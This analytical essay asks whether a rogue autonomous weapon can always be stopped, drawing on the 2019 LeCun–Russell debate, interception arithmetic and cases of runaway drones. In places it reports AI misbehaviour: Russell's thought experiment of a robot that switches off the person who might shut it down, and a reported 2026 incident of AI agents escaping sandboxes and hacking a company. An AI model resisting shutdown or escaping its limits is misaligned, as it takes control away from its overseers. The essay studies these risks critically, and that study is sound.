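# Can a rogue autonomous weapon always be stopped? Countermeasures and the offence-defence balance in AI-enabled arms

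## Autonomous weapons, countermeasures and the claim in dispute

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some are decades old, and *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Stuart Russell, 2022) reports that more than a dozen countries were working on highly capable new ones for use in the air, at sea and on land. A countermeasure is anything that stops a weapon from causing harm, whether by jamming it or by shooting it down. Armies routinely develop countermeasures against enemy weapons, but the dispute here is over whether people could always stop a dangerous machine that no responsible person controls.

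Some AI researchers think people could always stop a rogue autonomous weapon. They argue that a machine is a physical object, so people can break it, and that a second machine designed only to destroy the first would beat it. The argument emerged publicly in the autumn of 2019, when Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, put it to Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons.

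### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows US military policy. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" because the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many governments hold some version of it. It classifies a weapon by whether a human or the machine selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The United States defended that choice at the United Nations in 2024, arguing that technical criteria would soon go out of date. The resulting class is very broad, and Lundgren and Wood point out that it includes landmines, although the US directive excludes mines.

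Russell compares an autonomous weapon's autonomy to that of a chess program. People write and start the program, but they don't choose its moves, which depend on positions that arise only later in the game. The weapon's attacks likewise depend on what its camera picks up after launch.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, however much of the flying it does itself, because a person watches the video, picks the target and gives the order to attack. The person needs a radio link to do this, while an autonomous weapon can operate without one after launch.

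Missiles with seekers, sensors that let them home in on something such as the heat of an engine, cause more confusion. The American AIM-9, whose combat use dates to 1958 (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2021), steers itself towards a hot aircraft, but a pilot has already chosen which one. US policy classes such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The policy has a separate category for human-supervised weapons, which choose their own targets while an operator watches and can stop them. The Israeli Harpy also homes in on a signal, but no human picks out the particular radar it attacks. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds something to dive on, and a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is, according to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection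 by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). It listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match.

Weapons whose operators choose a group of targets fall in between. CNAS gives the example of an American missile designed to carry six submunitions as far as 190 miles, each of which would then search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. Under US policy, that is still semi-autonomous if an operator selected the group. The UN's expert group settled on a similar line in a report it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report covers lethal systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the human operating them. In a session that the United Nations also transcribed, the group's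 chair explained that a system with this capability is covered whatever purpose its designers had in mind. Choosing a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified counts as a human choice, but choosing a class of targets within which the machine finds its own does not. No binding rules are based on this wording so far. Governments meeting in Geneva that November agreed only to talk for two more years, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

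Lundgren and Wood count missile interception systems as autonomous weapons under the broad definition, because these systems also select and engage targets. Russell prefers to call them autonomous but not lethal, since they target missiles rather than people. On either description, some defences against autonomous weapons are themselves armed machines that fire without human approval.

### Three senses of "rogue"

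A rogue weapon is one that no responsible operator controls. A weapon can become rogue in three distinct ways, and people who argue about whether a rogue weapon can be stopped often have different ones in mind.

An autonomous weapon may malfunction. Russell mentions the possibility that a false alarm could set off real, automated retaliation when nobody has attacked or intends a war. Lundgren and Wood add the words "if properly functioning" to their definition so that the rules still cover a weapon that malfunctions.

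Somebody may capture or misuse an autonomous weapon. Russell's example of capture is a cyberattack that turns weapons against their owners once a war has started. A reported case of misuse involves the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. According to Russell, a 2021 UN report described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, in breach of an arms embargo. The drones apparently worked as their makers intended.

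A machine may also pursue aims that nobody gave it. The standard example is a thought experiment, again from Russell, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off before it does so, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

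The difference affects how each weapon can be stopped. A malfunctioning weapon still follows a design that its owner knows, and may respond to the owner's off switch. A captured weapon is controlled by a human opponent who can notice which defences work and change tactics. A machine with its own aims would do that planning itself and would have reason to avoid being stopped. Success against a faulty drone is therefore weak evidence that the same defences would stop one with its own aims. An enemy army's drone is not rogue in any of these senses, because a commander is responsible for it, but it has to get past the same defences, so the record of ordinary air defence is still relevant.

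### How a defender stops a weapon

Defenders follow a five-step engagement sequence: detect, identify, decide, engage and confirm. If a small attack drone approaches a power station, a radar, camera or microphone has to pick it up, and a person or software has to tell it apart from a bird or a friendly aircraft. The defenders then decide whether to act and with what, try to stop it, and check whether the attempt worked, since a miss means starting again with less time. Military manuals divide the process into more steps. For targets that appear at short notice, Sari lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

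All five steps must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Even an excellent interceptor fails if the radar misses the target. The argument from physical vulnerability concerns the "engage" step, with success at the other four largely assumed.

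Engagement takes two forms. Hard kill means physically damaging a weapon with a missile, a gun, a laser or another drone. Soft kill means jamming, deceiving or commanding it, for example by drowning out its radio link, feeding it a false position or ordering it to land. Lundgren and Wood observe that jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) attack a system's ability to navigate or communicate, not necessarily the vehicle itself, and that many such attacks cover a whole area rather than target one machine. This is useful against large numbers of drones. However, soft kill works only on weapons that depend on the ability under attack, so jamming radio links does not stop a drone that operates without one.

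Both forms can leave a hazard behind. Debris from a successful hard kill can fall on inhabited areas and kill people, as Lundgren and Wood note, and a drone that has gone off course still carries its explosive. Sometimes a defender needs neither form. The Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar it is homing in on stops transmitting, so a radar crew can save itself by switching the radar off, though the radar then detects nothing.

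### The exchange of 2019

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an opinion piece for *Scientific American* titled "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overrate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, where the comments turned into a debate among some of the best-known people in the field. Ben Pace (2019) preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

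Russell used the example of a coffee-fetching robot to argue that a machine could resist being switched off without any drive to dominate, because staying on helps with almost any goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence.

LeCun replied with five points. Three were about the machine's goals: the robot has no reason to protect itself after the coffee arrives, only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and competent ones would keep a way to add new terms to the goal when something unforeseen went wrong. The other two were about force. LeCun wrote that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that "its size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attacks". He added that the attacker doesn't have to be clever, since a virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. He also argued that a second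 machine built solely to neutralise the first "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reprinted all five points within days.

LeCun later described the list as a series of escalating solutions for the unlikely event that safeguards in the machine's goals failed, so force was his last resort and not his main reason for calm. His two points about force differ in strength. A machine open to physical attack can be damaged, but that does not establish how soon, by whom or at what cost. His confidence comes from the argument that a specialised defender would win given similar computing resources, but he did not say how defenders would make sure of having them. Whether specialists always beat generalists is a separate question that needs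 testing against cases.

Zador's version was more modest. He argued that killing humans is a risky plan for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because humans will retaliate. They might also build "protector robots", presumably at least as well armed as the coffee robots, whose only purpose is to prevent other robots from killing people. This is an argument from deterrence. The protectors make an attack riskier, but Zador did not say that they would always win. The argument is reasonable for a machine that weighs its risks, but it does not apply to a weapon that has simply malfunctioned, which cannot be deterred because it does not weigh risks.

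Russell called the proposal "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. He did not explain his objection, but Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, did so when he summed up the two sides. Bengio took Russell to mean that defensive robots could leave people worse off, because they would be armed and could have misaligned values themselves, meaning that the goals people gave them could differ from what those people wanted. Bengio thought the two sides disagreed partly over how much assurance is enough. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, and Russell was not, given the stakes. Bengio also worried that a person might unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, a risk neither side had said much about, and he thought such an AI could do great harm without being superintelligent.

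LeCun objected to one part of the summary, saying that the defenders he had in mind were police, not soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AI systems and not over humans. That answers the charge that he wanted robot armies, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about misalignment, since the limit on jurisdiction is one more goal the designers would have to get right. He also argued that if people can build AI capable of foiling their attempts to set its goals, they can build equally powerful AI to set those goals for them. He likened this to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to detect the other's fakes. Bengio, who had worked with such systems, answered that discriminators tend to be biased and that optimising against a fixed one does not work. Later in the thread he added that as AI systems and organisations grow more powerful,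 mistakes in their goals do more harm and leave less time to react.

The broader form of the argument relies on the premise that destruction is easier than creation. Nobody in the thread says this, and the exchange alone does not justify attributing it to LeCun. His remark about the virus comes closest, but he claims only that an attacker can be much less intelligent than its victim. He does not compare the effort of destroying a machine with the effort of building one.

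### LeCun's position since then

LeCun returned to the idea of defensive machines in an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024. *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, by Billy Perrigo, reports that when asked about a human who programs a wish to dominate into an AI, LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down the badly behaved ones, much as police or armies do. His argument had changed slightly to cover deliberate misuse as well as bad design. The defender would now win by being smarter, whereas in 2019 it had only needed to be specialised. He also compared the defenders to armies, a comparison he had earlier ruled out.

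By October 2026 LeCun was emphasising prevention. Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents that July. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, and the sandboxes meant to isolate them were leaky and badly designed. Eleven days later in Seoul, as Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no machine will suddenly appear with the power to rule over people.

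He may be right about all of that, but the 2019 claim would still be unresolved. Better sandboxes make a machine less likely to escape without affecting whether anyone can stop one that already has.

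## What "can always be neutralised" has to mean

The argument from physical vulnerability usually takes only a sentence or two. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Every weapon is a physical object.
2. Enough force will destroy any physical object.
3. Destroying a thing is easier than making it.
4. Therefore, defenders can always stop a rogue weapon.

LeCun's comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* amount to the first two lines, which are true of anything that flies, drives or floats. The broader version of the argument also claims that destroying is easier than making. That claim is disputable, but the conclusion would not follow even if the claim were true.

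"Destructible" describes only the weapon. Whether anyone stops it also depends on the defender, who has particular equipment in particular places and limited time to use it. To neutralise a weapon is to stop it before it does unacceptable harm, at a cost the defender can afford. The premises include no defender, deadline or budget, so they can't establish that a weapon can always be neutralised.

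A weapon's destruction does not by itself prove that it was neutralised. A one-way attack drone explodes when it hits its target, so it is destroyed even when its attack succeeds.

The argument becomes valid with an added premise, roughly that whenever a weapon goes rogue, some defender within reach will have the means to destroy it before it does unacceptable harm, and will be able to afford to. But that premise is almost the same as the conclusion. It may well hold for many weapons, but finding out which ones requires looking at radars, distances, missile stocks and reaction times. Knowing that machines are made of matter isn't enough. LeCun's comparison with a virus has the same problem. A virus can kill a person, but most infections don't, and a defender needs to know how often an attack on the machine will work.

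### Two ambiguities in "always"

A defender with no deadline has an excellent chance of stopping a rogue machine, because machines need fuel, power and repairs. LeCun was right to mention a machine's "needs" as well as its size, since an aircraft with an empty tank comes down whatever anyone does. How much this helps depends on whether the harm is gradual or sudden. Stopping a machine that attacks one lorry a day still saves the lorries it would have hit later, even if it takes a month. But if the machine makes a single strike on a power station, the defender has to stop it before impact, because destroying it later prevents none of the damage.

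The claim is also ambiguous about which countermeasures the defender has. It could mean that some countermeasure exists for every weapon, or it could make the much stronger claim that one set of countermeasures stops every weapon. Switching off a radar, for example, defeats a Harpy but not a drone that steers by its own camera.

In principle, the weaker claim would give people the stronger one if they owned every countermeasure. But they would have to buy them all before knowing which weapon was coming, place them wherever a weapon might strike and run them together, even though some interfere with others. For example, a radar crew that switches off its radar to escape a Harpy can't guide a missile with it at the same time.

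LeCun's second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, has this timing problem. If its builders design it against a particular rogue machine, they have to know what that machine is, and it remains at large while they work. If they build the defender in advance, they lose some of the advantage of specialising, because nobody has yet seen the machines it must stop. So even a defender that would win every time has to be built and in the right place before the fight starts.

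### The arithmetic of repeated shots

Nobody expects a single shot to work every time, and defenders can fire again. If each shot has a chance *p* of destroying the weapon, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the shots are also independent, so that a miss doesn't change the next shot's chance of success, the weapon survives *n* shots with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When each shot has a 70% chance of destroying the weapon, the weapon survives one shot 30% of the time, two shots 9%, three shots 2.7%, and four shots less than 1%.

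This helps the defender, because several mediocre shots add up to a good defence. The survival probability never reaches zero unless *p* is 1, so "always" is strictly false. This objection is minor, because people can live with a weapon that gets through once in a billion attempts, unless a single success would be catastrophic on a vast scale.

The number of attacking weapons matters much more. The interception rate is the share of attacking weapons that the defence stops before they reach their targets, and leakage is the share that gets through. With a 99% interception rate, five weapons get through on average in an attack by 500. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, which is roughly one attack in 150.

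To have even odds of stopping all 500 weapons, the defence would need an interception rate of about 99.86%. For a 99% chance, it would need a rate of about 99.998%. If each shot has a 70% chance of stopping its target, four shots at each weapon give an interception rate just above 99% and use 2,000 shots for the whole attack. Reaching 99.998% takes nine shots at each weapon, or 4,500 in total.

Defenders can save most of that ammunition by firing once, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. If each shot has a 70% chance of stopping its target, they would then need an average of about 1.4 shots per weapon, or a little over 700 in all. But they may not have time to check during a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive than the defence can engage in the time it has.

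Whether five leaks out of 500 count as success depends on the weapons. People in a city at war would welcome a 99% interception rate if each weapon carried a few pounds of explosive, but the same rate would be a disaster if each could kill thousands. An interception rate therefore can't establish that a defence has neutralised a threat unless we also know how much harm one leak does.

All of these figures assume that shots fail independently, but real failures often share a cause. Firing again does not help if the radar never picked up the target, or if every missile has the same faulty fuse. Let *c* be the chance of a shared failure that makes every shot miss. The weapon survives with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *c* is 5%, four shots at 70% each leave the weapon a 5.8% chance of survival, compared with 0.8% if failures were independent. A hundred more shots would not push it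 below 5%. The defender would do better to spend the money on something that fails for different reasons, such as a camera to back up the radar.

Shared failures also make a defence's record harder to interpret. Suppose a defence stops all 500 weapons in 99 attacks out of 100 and none in the other. Its average interception rate is still 99%, and an average of five weapons per attack still get through. It stops every weapon far more often than a defence with independent failures, but when it fails, all 500 get through. Someone who had seen only the 99 attacks it stopped would have no evidence that it could fail completely.

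### Runaway aircraft

The easiest rogue weapon to stop should be an aircraft that has simply malfunctioned. It is alone, it doesn't hide, dodge or shoot back, and its owner is often the one trying to bring it down. LeCun expected accidents, writing in the 2019 thread that there would be mistakes with AI as there were with early jetliners, which lost wings. Failure to stop such an easy target would be strong evidence against the claim that rogue weapons can "always" be neutralised.

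On 16 August 1956 the US Navy lost control of a Hellcat, a wartime fighter that it had converted into a radio-controlled target and painted bright red to make it easy to see. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* recounts that the aircraft took off from Point Mugu, on the California coast, at 11:34 a.m., stopped responding and headed for Los Angeles. Two Air Force Scorpion jets fired unguided rockets at it and missed every time. They fired 208 rockets, an often-repeated figure that appeared in the newspaper's front-page headline and matches the full load of two jets, each with two pods of 52. Amusing Planet's *The Battle of Palmdale* (2024) reports that each jet fired its rockets in three salvos, six in all.

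The six salvos' chances of a hit were far from independent. If they had been independent, and 50% each, the Hellcat would have survived only one time in 64. According to The X-Hunters, a team that searches for old crash sites, the crews first tried to fire automatically while turning, because the drone was turning almost continuously. The rockets repeatedly failed to launch because of a design fault in a system that both jets used. The crews then decided to aim by hand, but somebody had removed both jets' gun sights a month earlier, presumably because an automatic system seemed to make them unnecessary.

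The episode lasted "several tense hours", according to the Los Angeles Times, and ended when the Hellcat ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert. The rockets fired at it did far more damage than the Hellcat, which cut some power lines. The X-Hunters report that rockets burned 100 acres of brush near an oilfield and more than 350 acres elsewhere, and that 500 firefighters needed two days to control the fires. Fragments went through two homes in Palmdale and disabled a moving car, though nobody was hurt. Bomb disposal teams later recovered 13 unexploded rockets around the town.

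The rockets that the Scorpion pilots fired without success in 1956 were poorly suited to the job, since the Air Force intended them for use in large numbers against formations of Soviet bombers. Guided missiles have done better. On 13 September 2009, American controllers lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. It kept flying towards Tajikistan until a pilot shot it down. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes a military spokesman who said the order to fire came only after the controllers had exhausted every option for regaining control. The magazine called this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

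An F-15E fighter hit the Reaper with a heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, which knocked out the engine but did not bring the aircraft down alone. At the last minute its operator regained control and steered it into a remote mountainside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which drew on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* puts the crash at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time and mentions no civilian harm, but it gives no time for the loss of control, so the length of the episode is unclear. Bringing the Reaper down kept an armed aircraft out of another country, and the loss of the aircraft and a missile was modest by comparison.

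In October 2024, a Russian fighter, probably an Su-57, chased and shot down Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik, an experimental stealth drone the size of a fighter jet, after it strayed towards Ukrainian-held territory near Kostyantynivka. Kyiv Post cites intercepted radio traffic in which the pilot failed to restore the radio link, then received an order to fire a short-range missile. Neither government has officially explained the incident. Analysts quoted in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* said Russia had most likely lost control of the drone, perhaps because of Ukrainian jamming. Videos of the incident show only the end of the chase, so how long the drone had been out of control is unknown.

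The shot brought the drone down but probably failed in its purpose. The BBC's account assumes that the Russians fired to keep the drone out of enemy hands, but the wreckage fell where Ukrainian forces could collect it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine* reports that an outer wing and the engine were largely intact. Russia also lost one of very few prototypes. The BBC thought there were four, while Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* put the number at two. Russia also exposed one of about 30 Su-57s to Ukrainian air defences to shoot the drone down. The drone was carrying at least one glide bomb and, according to Kyiv Post, came down on a house.

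Turkish forces did better, though their target was harder and was not their own drone. On 15 December 2025 a small drone approached from the Black Sea. *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025) reports the ministry's account that the drone reflected little radar energy and that its altitude and speed were hard to measure. Operators combined radar with cameras, electronic sensors and early-warning systems to confirm its track, and F-16 fighters went up to find it. Defence24's *Violation of Turkish airspace* adds that it kept appearing and disappearing on radar. When the pilots saw it, it was flying in a straight line, as many drones do after losing their control link.

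The Turkish commanders let the drone fly on until it reached a thinly populated area about 200 kilometres from the coast, where an F-16 destroyed it. Defence24 identifies the weapon as an AIM-9X, an advanced and expensive version of the Sidewinder, though the ministry did not confirm this. Bianet's *Turkey warns Russia, Ukraine over Black Sea drone incident* reports that airliners bound for Ankara had to divert. The missile broke the drone into such small pieces that investigators struggled to establish where it came from. The ministry called the operation a success, which seems fair. But the drone had already crossed a good part of the country, and waiting was safe only because the drone flew straight and did not attack anything on the way.

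The accounts of the Turkish case give a distance but no duration, whereas Romania published exact times for a comparable interception. According to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Drone Neutralized by Romanian Air Force Pilot in National Airspace*, radar detected a lone drone off the coast at 09:39 on 24 July 2026. Two Italian jets scrambled at 09:48 and two Romanian F-16s at 10:56, and one of the F-16s shot the drone down over unpopulated land at 11:02. The interception took 83 minutes from detection, but only six from the F-16s' scramble. A defender can take that long to stop a single drone that isn't about to hit anything.

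Four successes in five cases, counting the Romanian one, is a misleading success rate because the cases include only aircraft that somebody managed to find. In May 2009, four months before the Reaper incident, an American Predator drone lost contact with its ground station and presumably crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) says that searchers had not found a crash site. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that investigates such accidents, described another Predator that lost its satellite link about 16 hours into a mission. Its crew never regained control, and nobody recovered the wreckage. Neither aircraft is known to have hurt anyone, but that was because of where they came down, not because a defender stopped them.

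Defenders can also lose track of a drone while they are trying to stop it. On 27 November 2026 Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, a cheap uncrewed aircraft built to destroy other drones, after an intruder briefly crossed its eastern border. NATO fighters took off as well. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that the interceptor returned without any confirmation of where the intruder had come from or whether anything had destroyed it. The Latvians could not complete the last step of the engagement sequence, which is to confirm the result.

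Fighter jets failed to shoot down a wandering drone in 2026, as they had in 1956. On the night of 11 November, the drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland and came back. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that the military detected it at about 1.20 a.m., and that NATO jets found it near the city of Kaunas but held their fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed. Searchers found the remains of one missile in a northern district, and the drone flew on into Latvia. Its type was still unknown that morning, and a military official thought a large Ukrainian attack on Russia the same night might have knocked it off course.

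The pilots near Kaunas waited for the same reason as the Turkish commanders, to avoid dropping wreckage on people. Waiting led to a safe shot in Turkey, but the drone in Lithuania got away. Both drones wandered over land without attacking anything. Waiting would not have been safe if either had been flying at a target in the city below.

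## Whether destruction is easier than creation

Destroying a thing is usually easier than making it, but this helps the attacker as well as the defender.

### The grounds for the premise

A machine's parts can be arranged in far more ways that fail than ways that work. Ten different parts can go into ten slots in 3,628,800 ways. If only one of those works, someone assembling the machine at random has less than one chance in three million of getting it right. A builder has to find that arrangement, while an attacker can settle for any other. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* that there are "vastly more ways of being dead" than of being alive (quoted by Today in Science History). Steven Pinker, in Edge's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, gives much the same reason why houses burn down and ships sink without anyone intending it.

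This helps explain why a hard hit usually disables a machine, but it doesn't make the machine easier to hit. The pilots who chased the runaway Hellcat in 1956 failed to shoot it down, though they destroyed a lot of brush.

An attacker also doesn't have to wreck the whole machine, because one broken part can stop it. Engineers call a machine that needs all its parts a series system, and its chance of working is found by multiplying the chances for each part, as with the steps in an engagement sequence. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces this rule to the German team behind the V-1, a flying bomb of the Second World War. A machine with 100 essential parts that each work 99% of the time works only about 37% of the time. If each part has an independent backup, the machine works about 99% of the time. Backups help less against an explosion, which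 can break a part and its spare together. Even so, losing an essential part doesn't always stop a machine immediately. The missile that knocked out the stray Reaper's engine in 2009 did not bring the aircraft down by itself.

Finally, a cheap object can ruin an expensive one. In *The strategy of conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) estimated that an ordinary school leaver had to work fairly hard to produce $3,000 or $4,000 of value in a year but could destroy a hundred times as much. He admitted that the calculation was hasty, but the gap is so wide that a more exact figure would hardly change the conclusion.

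In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun gives a more extreme example, a virus that kills a person despite being vastly smaller and simpler. But a virus uses its victim's cells to multiply, so a small dose can be enough. Interceptors don't multiply, and in air defence the drone is often cheaper than the missile that shoots it down.

### The target is easy to destroy too

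The same is true of whatever the weapon attacks. Power stations and people also have essential parts. The victim in LeCun's own example is human, and Bengio uses the same example as a warning in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He argues that an AI would not have to surpass people at everything to cause a catastrophe, since even a virus, "the least intelligent entity", could destroy humanity.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, accepts in *Review of The making of the atomic bomb* (2016) that destruction is easier than creation, and finds this alarming. He describes how explosives and then nuclear weapons multiplied people's power to destroy, and introduces the asymmetry with the word "unfortunately".

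In *When Technology Overtakes Security*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2013) makes a slightly different comparison, writing that it is easier to destroy something than to prevent its destruction, defend against it or recover from it. This is closer to the defender's problem, which is to keep, say, a power station running rather than to build a drone. The defender protects the power station by destroying the attacking drone, so the ease of destruction helps both sides.

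A weapon, like its target, can be easier to destroy than to make, so the useful comparison is whether the defender can destroy the weapon sooner, and in a long campaign more cheaply, than the weapon can destroy its target. Suppose that a drone costs $50,000 to build and $10,000 to shoot down, and that it can wreck a transformer that costs $5 million to build. If the drone takes twenty minutes to arrive and the defenders need five to shoot it down, they save the transformer. If the drone arrives in two minutes, they lose the transformer, even though the costs are the same. Costs matter more when attacks continue. If shooting down each drone cost $500,000 instead, defenders would sensibly pay that once to save the transformer, but an attacker who kept sending $50,000 drones could exhaust their budget.

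Defences also have essential parts, such as radar, and an attacker who breaks one may not need to break anything else. Defenders usually also have many places to protect. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because the defence must secure many weak points while the attacker needs only one success. If an attacker strikes ten power stations that each have an independent 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is about 60%.

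Protecting a target with several defences gives the defender an advantage. An attacker with an even chance of passing each of three independent layers gets through all three one time in eight. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which is about attacks on computer networks, says defenders benefit partly because attackers must penetrate all the defences and because attacks take time.

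### Three pairs of weapon and target

A small drone carrying a few pounds of explosive is fragile, but if it attacks a concrete shelter, the defenders may not need to shoot it down. Suppose that breaking through takes 20 hits on the same spot. If the defenders stop half the drones, the attacker needs about 40, and the defenders can use the time this takes to bring help or move whatever is inside. The optimists are right about this case, mostly because the concrete is hard to break through.

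Hardening a target also forces the attacker to aim better. Schelling points out that an average miss of two or three miles may not matter to someone firing a nuclear missile at a large city. But the attacker may need several missiles to land one close enough to destroy a weapon in a deep reinforced-concrete shelter.

If the same drone attacks a crowd in an open square, its fragility helps the defenders much less. A guard could easily break the drone but has to see it and hit it before it explodes, and one explosion is enough to kill people. Schelling cites the military historian Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that after five centuries of firearms, nobody had found an adequate answer to the bullet. Brodie was disputing the claim that people have always found a counter to every weapon. A thick wall will stop a bullet, and modern body armour stops many, but people in a crowd rarely wear armour.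 Police protect crowds from gunmen mainly by stopping the gunman, preferably before he fires. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon is to find it before launch.

A direct hit would wreck a long-range nuclear missile, but hitting one is very hard, and a city can't move out of its way. Schelling observed that nobody can hide Chicago, bury it in a blast-proof cavern or keep it ten miles off the ground. He thought a defence with a 50-50 chance of saving the city from a multi-megaton bomb would be discouraging, and doubted that the United States could manage even that. He was also unimpressed by a defence that would force the enemy to triple the size of the attack, since the enemy might buy more missiles.

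A city's size protects it as a whole against small weapons, but it offers little protection against a thermonuclear bomb.

### Why mutual fragility rewards whoever strikes first

Unlike a crowd or a transformer, an armed opponent can shoot back. When two armed sides face each other, each side's weapons are targets for the other. If those weapons are easy to destroy, there is a further danger that one side will attack first for fear that the other is about to. Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot, and the one who shoots first is more likely to live.

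In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fears of a surprise attack could multiply even between two rational players. In an example from his later book, each side gets a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is the best result for both, so neither would attack if it trusted the other completely.

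Let *q* be the chance that the other side attacks. Attacking then yields 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, and holding back yields (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q*, so attacking is the better choice once *q* exceeds 50%. If both sides' weapons become more fragile, so that the victim of a surprise attack gets −2 instead of −0.5, this threshold falls to 20%. Each side then needs much less suspicion to justify an attack, even though neither has become more aggressive.

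Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a case in which weapons that are easier to destroy make the world more dangerous. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. One route is a "safe first strike". Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which nuclear weapons were somewhat more fragile, so that one explosion destroyed others over a wider area, and in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then have come through relatively unscathed, or at least believed that it would, and mutual fear could easily have started a war.

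Bostrom considers the general hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. But the danger of a safe first strike doesn't depend on the whole hypothesis being true, and it was a practical concern for Cold War planners.

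This reasoning also applies to a rogue machine with aims of its own. Zador's "protector robots" could deter such a machine only if enough of them would survive an attack. If they are easy to destroy, the machine has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to attack it at the first suspicion, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### Hardening, dispersal, spare capacity and repair

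Defenders can make their forces less vulnerable by putting equipment underground, spreading it out or hiding it, and by keeping more of it than they need. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10% chance of survival, since about 200 would be left in either case.

Spare capacity can help more than its numbers suggest. Schelling supposes that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of them:

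- If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker has to destroy half, which takes one shot at each, or about 200 shots.
- If it starts with 400, the attacker has to destroy three-quarters, which takes two shots at each, or about 800.
- If it starts with 800, the attacker has to destroy seven-eighths, which takes three shots at each, or about 2,400.

Destroying four times as many missiles takes about twelve times as many shots. This calculation assumes that the attacker fires everything at once or can't see which targets are already destroyed. The same arithmetic would help a large force of rogue weapons if people were trying to destroy it.

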